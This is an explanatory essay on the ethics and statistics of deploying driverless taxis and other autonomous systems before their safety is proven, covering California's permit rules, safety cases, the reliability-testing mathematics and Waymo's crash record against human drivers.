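# Moral responsibility for deploying autonomous systems when the evidence of their safety is uncertain

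## What is being decided when an autonomous system is deployed?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions in a task without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and others include inspection drones, crewless ships and some weapons. Deployment means putting such a system into ordinary use, where its failures can harm people outside the test programme. Testing can find faults and make failures rarer, but it cannot show that a machine working among people will never injure or kill one of them. Whoever deploys it therefore exposes others to a risk of harm, often without asking them. Engineers, lawyers and moral philosophers have written about when that is acceptable, and most of their evidence comes from cars.

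Suppose a company has built a driverless taxi for one city. The car has passed every test its engineers set and has covered tens of thousands of miles on the city's streets with an employee at the wheel, then as many again with the seat empty. In simulation, it crashes less often than human drivers do. Everyone at the company accepts that it may hurt someone. The directors can open the service to the whole city next month, open it in stages, starting with thirty cars in daylight and away from the fastest roads, or keep testing for a year while residents continue to risk crashes in cars driven by people.

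### From testing to deployment

California has turned this decision into a sequence of permits. A manufacturer begins with supervised testing, in which a person in the driver's seat watches the road and can take control at once. It then tests with no driver, and only after that applies to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement of its current rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) puts the total before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles or more. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that at least 26 other US states have less prescriptive rules.

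The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as any operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets members of the public ride in a test car as long as nobody pays, and pedestrians encounter the cars in both phases. Driverless testing also already removes the human supervisor from the driver's seat. Deployment mostly adds scale, along with the claim that the trial is over and the car is ready.

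Whether a system is ready depends on where it will operate, because every test result applies to a particular operating domain. This domain, which engineers and regulators call the "operational design domain", consists of the places, conditions and tasks for which the makers designed the system and the authorities approved it. The taxi's domain might be one city's streets, day and night, in light rain but not in dense fog. California regulators want the test miles spread throughout the intended domain, and the manufacturer must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it. A company that later wants to change the approved conditions may have to submit an updated safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles.

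A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, in *Building a credible case for safety*, describe it as a company's formal explanation of how it concluded that a car was safe enough to drive without a human. In California, the argument has to establish that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The word "unreasonable" matters because no safety case claims zero risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a vocabulary of risk for automated driving, points out that a car carries some risk even when it behaves exactly as specified. For example, a car may brake the instant it should when a child runs out from behind a parked van, and still hit her. Residual harm is the harm a system still causes after every reasonable precaution and test.

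Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. The fullest public account of how a company does this comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a launch, including cybersecurity and the predicted collision rate compared with a human benchmark. The paper omits the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree which measures to use. It also concedes that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into a single figure, so the last step is a qualitative judgement by senior staff. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a shorter account for the public, acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness.

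Favarò and colleagues treat approval as a decision about how to launch as well as whether to. Managers can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, release new software to a few cars before the rest, divide the permitted miles among cities, and cap the total. A cap limits expected harm, which is the chance of a crash per mile, times its severity, times the miles driven. If the company predicts one serious injury per two million miles and the true rate is twice that, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.2 instead of 0.1 for a fleet held to 200,000 miles, and 20 instead of 10 for a fleet that drives 20 million.

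Tesla introduced its Austin taxi service in stages. The service began in June 2025 with company monitors in the front passenger seat. InsideEVs reported that Tesla later sent out cars without monitors, at least one of them apparently followed by a chase car. Staging exposes fewer people while the company learns, but it is still deployment, and one of the first thirty cars can kill someone.

### Forbidden, permitted or required, and for whom

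Each of the directors' options could be forbidden, permitted or required. A citywide launch is forbidden if choosing it would be wrong, merely permitted if the company may launch but may also do something else, and required if any alternative, such as waiting or a smaller launch, would be wrong. Good test results might show that the company may launch but fall far short of showing that it must. The answer can also differ between options. For example, a citywide launch might be forbidden while launching thirty cars in daylight and testing for another year are both permitted.

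Different decision-makers can face different decisions. The developer builds and tests the system. The operator runs the service, choosing streets and hours within the approved domain, keeping the sensors clean and pulling cars off the road when something looks wrong. A public authority decides whether to allow these activities. Waymo is both developer and operator, but California's rules also cover manufacturers that supply their driving systems to someone else.

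If the taxi company meets every condition in the law, the official handling its application may be required to grant the permit, but the company has no duty to use it. If the company's engineers know of a flaw that the application does not reveal, the company acts wrongly in launching, even though the authority acts properly in granting the permit. An operator might also have to keep cars in the garage during a storm, even if the permit allows them to drive in it.

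Much of this divergence comes from unequal evidence. The developer has the test logs, while the DMV receives a description of the safety case, with mileage and crash reports, and can ask for more. Outsiders have had far less evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, complained that most companies do not report how many miles their driverless cars cover, so a crash rate cannot be calculated (Fortune, 2026). California's new rules require mileage data, but elsewhere a passenger or a city council may have to judge the taxi's safety from the company's claims and a list of crashes.

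Public authorities also make separate decisions about deployment. On July 30, 2026, the federal road-safety regulator cleared the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 of its purpose-built vehicles a year. As The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* pointed out, this did not give Zoox the right to charge for rides in California, and its San Francisco trips stayed free. Even within California, a company may need more than one approval. After the DMV approved a new operating domain for Waymo's taxis in November 2025, the company submitted that domain to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which has its own requirements for robotaxi services.

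### What "responsible" can mean

A month after the launch, one of the taxis turns across the path of a cyclist towing a trailer and breaks her leg. People will ask who is responsible, which can mean several different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Porter and colleagues define a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. This definition is broad enough that the taxi's turn, last week's software update and the cyclist's choice of street were all causes of the crash, so identifying something as a cause does not show that anyone was at fault.

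Others will ask whose job it was to prevent the crash. The engineer in charge of collision tests had a duty to check how the car handles unusual bicycles. Such duties exist before anything goes wrong, and a person can breach one even if nobody gets hurt.

A separate question is who must answer for the crash, in the sense of owing an explanation. Porter and colleagues set three conditions: the person helped cause the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The directors who approved the launch plausibly meet all three, at least if foreseeing crashes of some kind is enough. They may also have a good explanation. A person deserves blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. A manager who saw the taxi misjudge trailers in simulation and hid the report would deserve blame.

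Deployment also raises the question of who pays the cyclist's hospital bill. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can exist without blame. California will not issue a deployment permit until the manufacturer proves that it can pay damages. Liability can even exist without causation. Porter and colleagues count causing the harm among the conditions of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible who made no causal contribution, as it may hold an employer liable for an employee's negligence.

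The taxi itself can be the answer to only some of these questions. It can cause a crash and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot owe an explanation, deserve blame or bear liability, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Some classifications add a question about character. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises it, includes how trustworthy a person or organisation is. Trustworthiness matters before the launch because the authority has to rely on evidence the company produced.

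In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. The driver had been negligent, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Porter and colleagues observe that she alone carried criminal liability; prosecutors did not charge the company, although investigators had documented engineering failures. A deployed taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so no one on board can take the blame in this way.

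### Two kinds of uncertainty

The directors are unsure how often known failures will happen and whether there are others they have never imagined. More testing helps with both, though not equally.

Some failures are of a known kind, even if their rate is uncertain. For example, engineers may have seen an autonomous taxi brake late for cyclists at dusk. They can count the cases and estimate a rate, with a range that will narrow as the miles accumulate, though slowly, because serious crashes are so rare per mile. They can also compare the result with human drivers and price the insurance.

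Nobody can test for a failure that no one has thought of, count how often it happens, or put a range on its likelihood. New America's *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law* (2016) described road conditions as an "open set" because manufacturers cannot predict every situation and so cannot test every one. California's rules suggest that a safety case explain how testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". Favarò and colleagues offer an indirect way to address the unknown ones, which is to track how fast the company still discovers new situations with a high potential for injury. If it finds several every month, many more probably remain than if discoveries have become rare. This is sensible, but it works only for the conditions in which the company has been looking, so a year without new discoveries in Phoenix is little evidence of how the system will handle Boston in February.

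Simulation has the same weakness, since its designers can include only what they know about. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris whose engineers wrote 20 formal requirements and checked them in simulation and on a physical testbed. The limits of the real hardware caused problems for requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Farrell and colleagues regard the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem, because sophisticated reasoning in a complex environment makes behaviour hard to predict.

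An unforeseen failure is also worse in a fleet than in a single human driver, because every car running the same software may share it. Deploying thirty cars first might reveal the fault before it occurs in three thousand, if someone is monitoring them and has the authority to stop the service. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has been enough for Waymo to block a planned deployment or restrict one already under way.

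### What good test results leave open

Even if the taxi injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and years of service revealed no serious unexpected problems, two objections to the launch would remain that no amount of test driving could answer.

A driverless taxi will not hit the same people human drivers would have hit, so some of its victims would have been safe if the company had not deployed it. New America raised this worry in 2016, and a lower total number of deaths does not by itself resolve it.

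The other question is who is morally responsible for the harm. If the engineers tested with care, the directors weighed the evidence honestly, and the authority applied its rules, the cyclist with the broken leg might have no one she can fairly hold responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

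## How much safety can testing and operation prove?

Both objections would apply even if the company knew exactly how dangerous its taxi was. In practice, it has to estimate the danger from a limited number of miles, and deaths are so rare per mile that even a long test without one leaves the estimate very uncertain.

### Miles without a death

In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose the taxi company wants to show that its car kills people less often than that. The best possible result is a test in which nobody dies, so the company needs to know how long such a test must be.

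Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is a constant r, independent of what happens in other miles. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is very small. The company wants a test long enough that a car with a death rate of r or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 2.996, so n is about 3/r.

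Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 2,500 could do it in six months, but running that many driverless cars among the public would already amount to deploying them.

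The "95% confidence" that such a test provides means that a car no safer than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the car is safer than human drivers.

By the same rule, if nobody dies in the 100,000 miles that California requires before a commercial driverless service, that rules out only death rates above roughly 2,750 times the human rate. More common events take less driving to test. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a driverless car matches human drivers on those measures would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. But a low crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a driverless car might crash less often and still have a larger share of fatal crashes.

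If someone dies during the test, the company needs more miles. A car at the human rate would cause an average of m = rn deaths over the test. The chance that it causes at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74, which takes 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths adds m²/2 inside the bracket and raises the requirement to 578 million. The company should choose its rule in advance. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, and otherwise to continue to 435 million and allow one death, a car at the human rate gets two chances to pass and does so nearly 8% of the time.

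### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A car can be safer than human drivers and still fail this test. If its true death rate were 20% below theirs, it would cause 2.4 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have only about a 9% chance of causing none. To prove an improvement of that size, the company has to let deaths happen and show that there are fewer than human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

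Small counts vary a lot by chance, typically by about the square root of the count. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and the safer car about 9. Chance can easily shift the car's total by 3, which is more than the difference between them. Over 5 billion miles, the expected totals are about 54 and 43, and the gap is just large enough to meet the usual 95% standard. But Kalra and Paddock point out that a car that really was 20% safer would meet the standard only half the time over that distance. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, during which the car would kill about 99 people.

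Smaller improvements are much harder to prove. The gap between the death totals grows in proportion to the miles driven, while random variation grows only with the square root of the miles, so proving an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many miles. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for their 100 cars. These figures are also based on a fixed and exactly known human death rate, although the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

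### The same problem in aircraft software

In a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND study had overlooked two papers from the early 1990s that reached the same conclusion about aerospace software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

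Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell steeply with each repair, and assumed that the trend would continue. On that assumption, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

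In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) imagined an observer who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. For a 50% chance of running for a billion more hours without failing, it must already have run for a billion.

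Cars do not need to be quite as reliable as airliners, but the reliability they need is still hard to demonstrate. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at about one failure per 100 million hours and judges that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. By the rule derived above, demonstrating that rate through operation alone would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for one machine.

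### Counting what was known before the test

The zero-failure rule ignores everything the company knew before the test began. It requires 275 million miles whether or not the company has spent years verifying an independent emergency-braking system. In a reply on the mailing list, Strigini (2025) defended RAND's conclusion but thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to a developer's existing confidence.

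Bayesian statistics can answer that question. An assessor begins with a prior, a judgement of how probable each hypothesis is before the test, and revises it according to how well each hypothesis predicts the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to RAND's problem, and its simplest case can be worked by hand.

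Suppose the taxi either meets its engineering target and is 100 times safer than human drivers, or is no safer than they are. The assessor is 90% confident that it meets the target, which is odds of 9 to 1, and wants to be 95% confident, which is odds of 19 to 1. The test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Miles without a death favour the safer hypothesis because a safer car is more likely to produce them. Driving n such miles multiplies the odds by e^(dn), where d is the difference between the two death rates, 1.079 per 100 million miles. The odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

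The answer changes dramatically with the prior:

| Confidence before the test that the car meets its target | Clean miles needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues prove that considering only two possibilities gives the worst case for an assessor who can defend the 90% figure but nothing more detailed. All the remaining doubt falls on a car with exactly the human death rate, which is the unacceptable car that is hardest to rule out with clean miles. They call the method conservative Bayesian inference.

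A single death can cancel the advantage of a strong prior. A death is 100 times more likely with the worse car, so it divides the odds by 100, and the company needs another 427 million miles without a death to restore them. That brings the total to 496 million miles, more than the 435 million that the classical method requires after one death. The full worst-case method requires even more miles.

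It is hard to see how a driverless-car company could justify a prior of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight earlier successes, each a system that met an equally demanding target, and no driverless-car company has that record.

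Strigini makes a related point about expert analysis in a set of slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025). He imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of at most one in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100 flights. A passenger who knows only that a model is newly certified then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the chance that the analysis was wrong. The 10% is only an illustration, but Strigini maintains that careful and expensive safety analyses often turn out to be wrong, even when nobody has been dishonest.

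### When the car or the city changes

All these calculations are for a car and roads that don't change, but companies keep updating their cars' software. Koopman (2025), a specialist in driverless-car safety, objected in the mailing-list discussion that every update could invalidate the experience gathered before it, and that updates may come as often as weekly. Chambers (2025) went further, arguing that changing a single line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours.

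Discarding all the old miles after any change is too strict in practice, since some changes don't affect safety and engineers can often tell which. But other changes can make a system less safe. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. A company therefore needs some reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and the strength of that reason determines how many of the old miles still count.

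Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a new version needs, depending on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough in the example above. An assessor who is certain can carry all of those miles over and needs no more. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million. One who is 80% sure needs another 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. That is because the old version's assessment began with 90% confidence that it met its target, whereas the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

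The same mathematics applies when a car moves to a new operating domain. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that has driven in a city through the winter and now has to be assessed for the summer. In their example, difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 traffic scenarios that the car handled without failure in winter count as only about 120 in summer. A company moving from summer to winter would struggle to justify assuming that the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the software doesn't change, and leave updates to future work.

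### Failures that happen together

The zero-failure rule treats each mile as a separate trial, but cars that share software and a city can fail together. Suppose the taxi cannot cope when a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and the city has one such power cut every two years. In that time, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would cover about 44 million miles but give the company only one test of this hazard.

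Power cuts can also strain the remote staff who help driverless taxis in situations the cars cannot handle. Koopman warns companies in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* to plan for many cars needing help at once. A test with a few requests for help each hour provides little evidence of what would happen with hundreds in the same minute.

Backup software inside the car raises a similar problem. If a main system and its backup each miss one hazard in 10,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli showed that experiments cannot justify that assumption at very high levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini explained that it is likely to be false because some situations are harder than others, so a program is more likely to fail where another has failed. If the backup misses a tenth of the hazards that the main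 system misses, both will miss one hazard in 100,000, which is a thousand times the rate for unrelated mistakes.

Poor records can hide the kind of failure that occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned manoeuvre. In their example it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice intervening needlessly and twice failing to intervene when needed. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish this monitor from one that missed four real dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that attempts to interpret such a log cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

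### Scenarios that nobody simulated

Besides logging miles, companies run the car through dangerous scenarios, mostly in simulation, where they can repeatedly test how it responds to a child stepping into the road without hurting anyone. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this kind of testing still lacks a sound rule for when to stop. Testers can cover every scenario on their list and still not know how likely the car is to crash in the next one it meets on the road. To work that out, they would need to know how often each type of scenario occurs in real traffic and how often the car fails in it.

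Testing hand-picked scenarios can find some faults sooner than ordinary driving would, but not all. For example, testers might divide driving into 100 types of scenario and test each equally, when a fault affects only one type. Scenario testing will probably find the fault much sooner if that type makes up one ten-thousandth of real driving, but ordinary driving will probably find it first if that type makes up a third.

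Testers also need to check whether the simulator matches the road. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Running twice as many simulations raises this to 91%, and they then have to improve the simulator itself. This comparison is useful because near misses are common. 500 road scenarios would almost certainly include no deaths, so a simulator that also produced none could match the road data perfectly and still be badly wrong about fatal crashes.

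Koopman doubts that more data will ever cover the rare cases. He says their distribution has a "heavy tail", meaning there are huge numbers of them, each very unlikely but together too common to ignore. Suppose there are 1,000 different fatal hazards, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Together they kill someone every 100 million miles, about as often as human drivers do, and fixing one after it has killed someone removes a thousandth of the risk. Many rare cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should drive on after stopping at a stop sign fixed in the ground, but not while a construction worker is holding the same sign on a pole.

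Retraining may not fix a fault, even one that engineers have found. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems trained as a single network, from camera image to steering, are hard to fix because engineers cannot easily tell which new data will correct a particular behavior.

### Putting the evidence together

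No single method is enough, so companies combine them in a safety case. For the taxi, the safety case might include the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk to cyclists. Engineers first analyze the design, listing the ways the car could hit a cyclist and rating each by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises, and whether anyone could still prevent the crash. They then simulate thousands of versions of the worst ones. Track tests and road data show whether the simulated bicycles and sensors behave like real ones, and operation after launch may reveal hazards the engineers missed.

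Salako and Muhammad summarise four industry standards that guide this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning parts, and ISO 21448 those that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or algorithms are inadequate. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI components, and UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence that an autonomous system is safe.

A safety case can justify more confidence than mileage alone because its parts make up for one another's gaps, but those parts are not independent. If nobody thought of bicycle trailers during the design analysis, probably nobody put them in the simulator either. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They recommended a Bayesian calculation instead, though they warned that adding a good development record to a long test without failures would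 raise confidence only modestly. Waymo, which relies on a final judgement by senior staff, could also be criticised for combining evidence informally.

A more basic criticism is that the company writes the argument itself, so it decides which claims to make, which hazards matter and what counts as success. Koopman and Widen (2024) describe driverless taxis in San Francisco that interfered with emergency crews, often by stopping to avoid the risk of a crash. In an argument built around collisions, such a stop counts as a success, even if it delays an ambulance. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman asks who deals with the car when it leaves the environment its safety case covers. In his slides *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, since it assumes a given environment, while real environments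 keep changing and nobody can describe them completely.

The company can also choose a flattering comparison, which can mislead even if every figure is accurate. Koopman warns that it might count only crashes in which its car was mostly at fault, or compare driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes ice, darkness and drunk drivers.

Two practices can limit these problems. Assurance 2.0, an approach that Salako and Muhammad describe, requires a safety argument to deal explicitly with "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. An outside reviewer can then see whether the company has answered the strongest ones. Strigini recommends backup claims. For example, a company that argues for one accident in 10 million trips should also show, on separate grounds, that the rate cannot be worse than one in 10,000 even if the main argument fails.

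A company can also tie the size of its launch to the evidence it has. Salako and Muhammad cite a method that Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at one stage supports a cautious prediction about the next. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other evidence needs 1.9 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the next 100,000 will also be free of deaths. A company with strong design evidence could expand faster, but after a major software update it would have to show again how many of its earlier miles still count as evidence.

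## What does the record of driverless taxis show?

The taxi company in the example has no public record yet. Waymo has the largest record that outsiders can examine. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance required by the zero-failure rule, but the distance must be driven without any deaths, and people have died in crashes involving these cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and the evidence about them is much stronger.

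### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers and updates it as new crash reports come in. Through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Even with so few Waymo crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from an 85% to a 99% reduction. For crashes with any reported injury, the totals are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Both comparisons include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

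The figures for human drivers start from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They then adjust for where the taxis go, because some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and six downtown. If they do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5.

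The researchers also have to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. A company must tell the federal road-safety regulator about any driverless crash in which someone alleges an injury, but the regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, compared with Waymo's 0.67, and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%. The comparison of serious injuries has no such correction.

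Older cars also raise the human average. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. An earlier study led by Swiss Re, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. These are claims by third parties, so they come closer to measuring fault than a count of every crash. For example, a Waymo hit while waiting at a red light is less likely to appear among them.

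### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), addresses the reporting problem by reducing the driverless crash count instead of adjusting the human one. The researchers read the narratives in federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept only the crashes that "a reasonable person" would, or might, have reported to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

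| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

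The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the crashes. Before sorting, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is well above the human rate. The researchers discarded 308 of them as too minor. For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, a reasonable person would have to have reported nearly half of those 308. That seems unlikely, since only 16% of the discarded crashes across all companies showed any sign of police involvement.

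The Austin result is based on two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. The company has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

The comparison is harder in San Francisco because the two sources disagree about how often human drivers crash. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the lower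 human figure, and that comparison is biased against Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that police would often not record for a human driver. Waymo's cars therefore have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either benchmark, though the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used.

### Objections to the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected several researchers' criticisms of Waymo's record. The Argument published a direct reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*.

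One complaint was that Waymo controls the evidence. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and did not have the raw data. The crash reports are public, and Waymo posts files that let other people repeat its calculations. The IIHS study, which came out six months later, also supplies some of the independent analysis Liu wanted. But the IIHS researchers, like everyone else, had to get the mileage from Waymo. A modest error in the mileage would not matter much, because Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage to hide a crash rate as high as the human one in the IIHS data.

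Liu also thought the comparison unfair because Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo and IIHS partly address this by leaving freeways out of the human figures, but the match is still imperfect. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. No adjustment can show how the cars would do on roads they have hardly used. Waymo has driven few freeway miles and excludes them from its comparison, so its results are a poor guide to how safe a freeway service would be.

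Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive about half their California mileage with nobody inside to hurt. Koopman reasons that an ordinary taxi carries a driver all the time and a passenger half the time, an average of 1.5 people, while a robotaxi has no driver and so averages 0.5. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to robotaxi occupants even if the two crashed equally often. The effect is visible in the IIHS data, where 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones.

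Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag goes off in any vehicle are also down by 82%. This is good evidence that the cars crash less, not just that fewer people are in them when they crash. Someone deciding whether to ride in the taxi should still correct the injury figures for empty seats, since the published rate makes riding look safer than it is. A city council counting injuries on its streets has less reason to, although empty trips also add traffic.

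Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that the figures include unknown amounts of help from remote staff. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance followed industry best practice. The crash record is a fair measure of the service people encounter, which includes that help. But outsiders do not know how many cars each staff member looks after, so they cannot tell whether the service would stay as safe if each looked after more.

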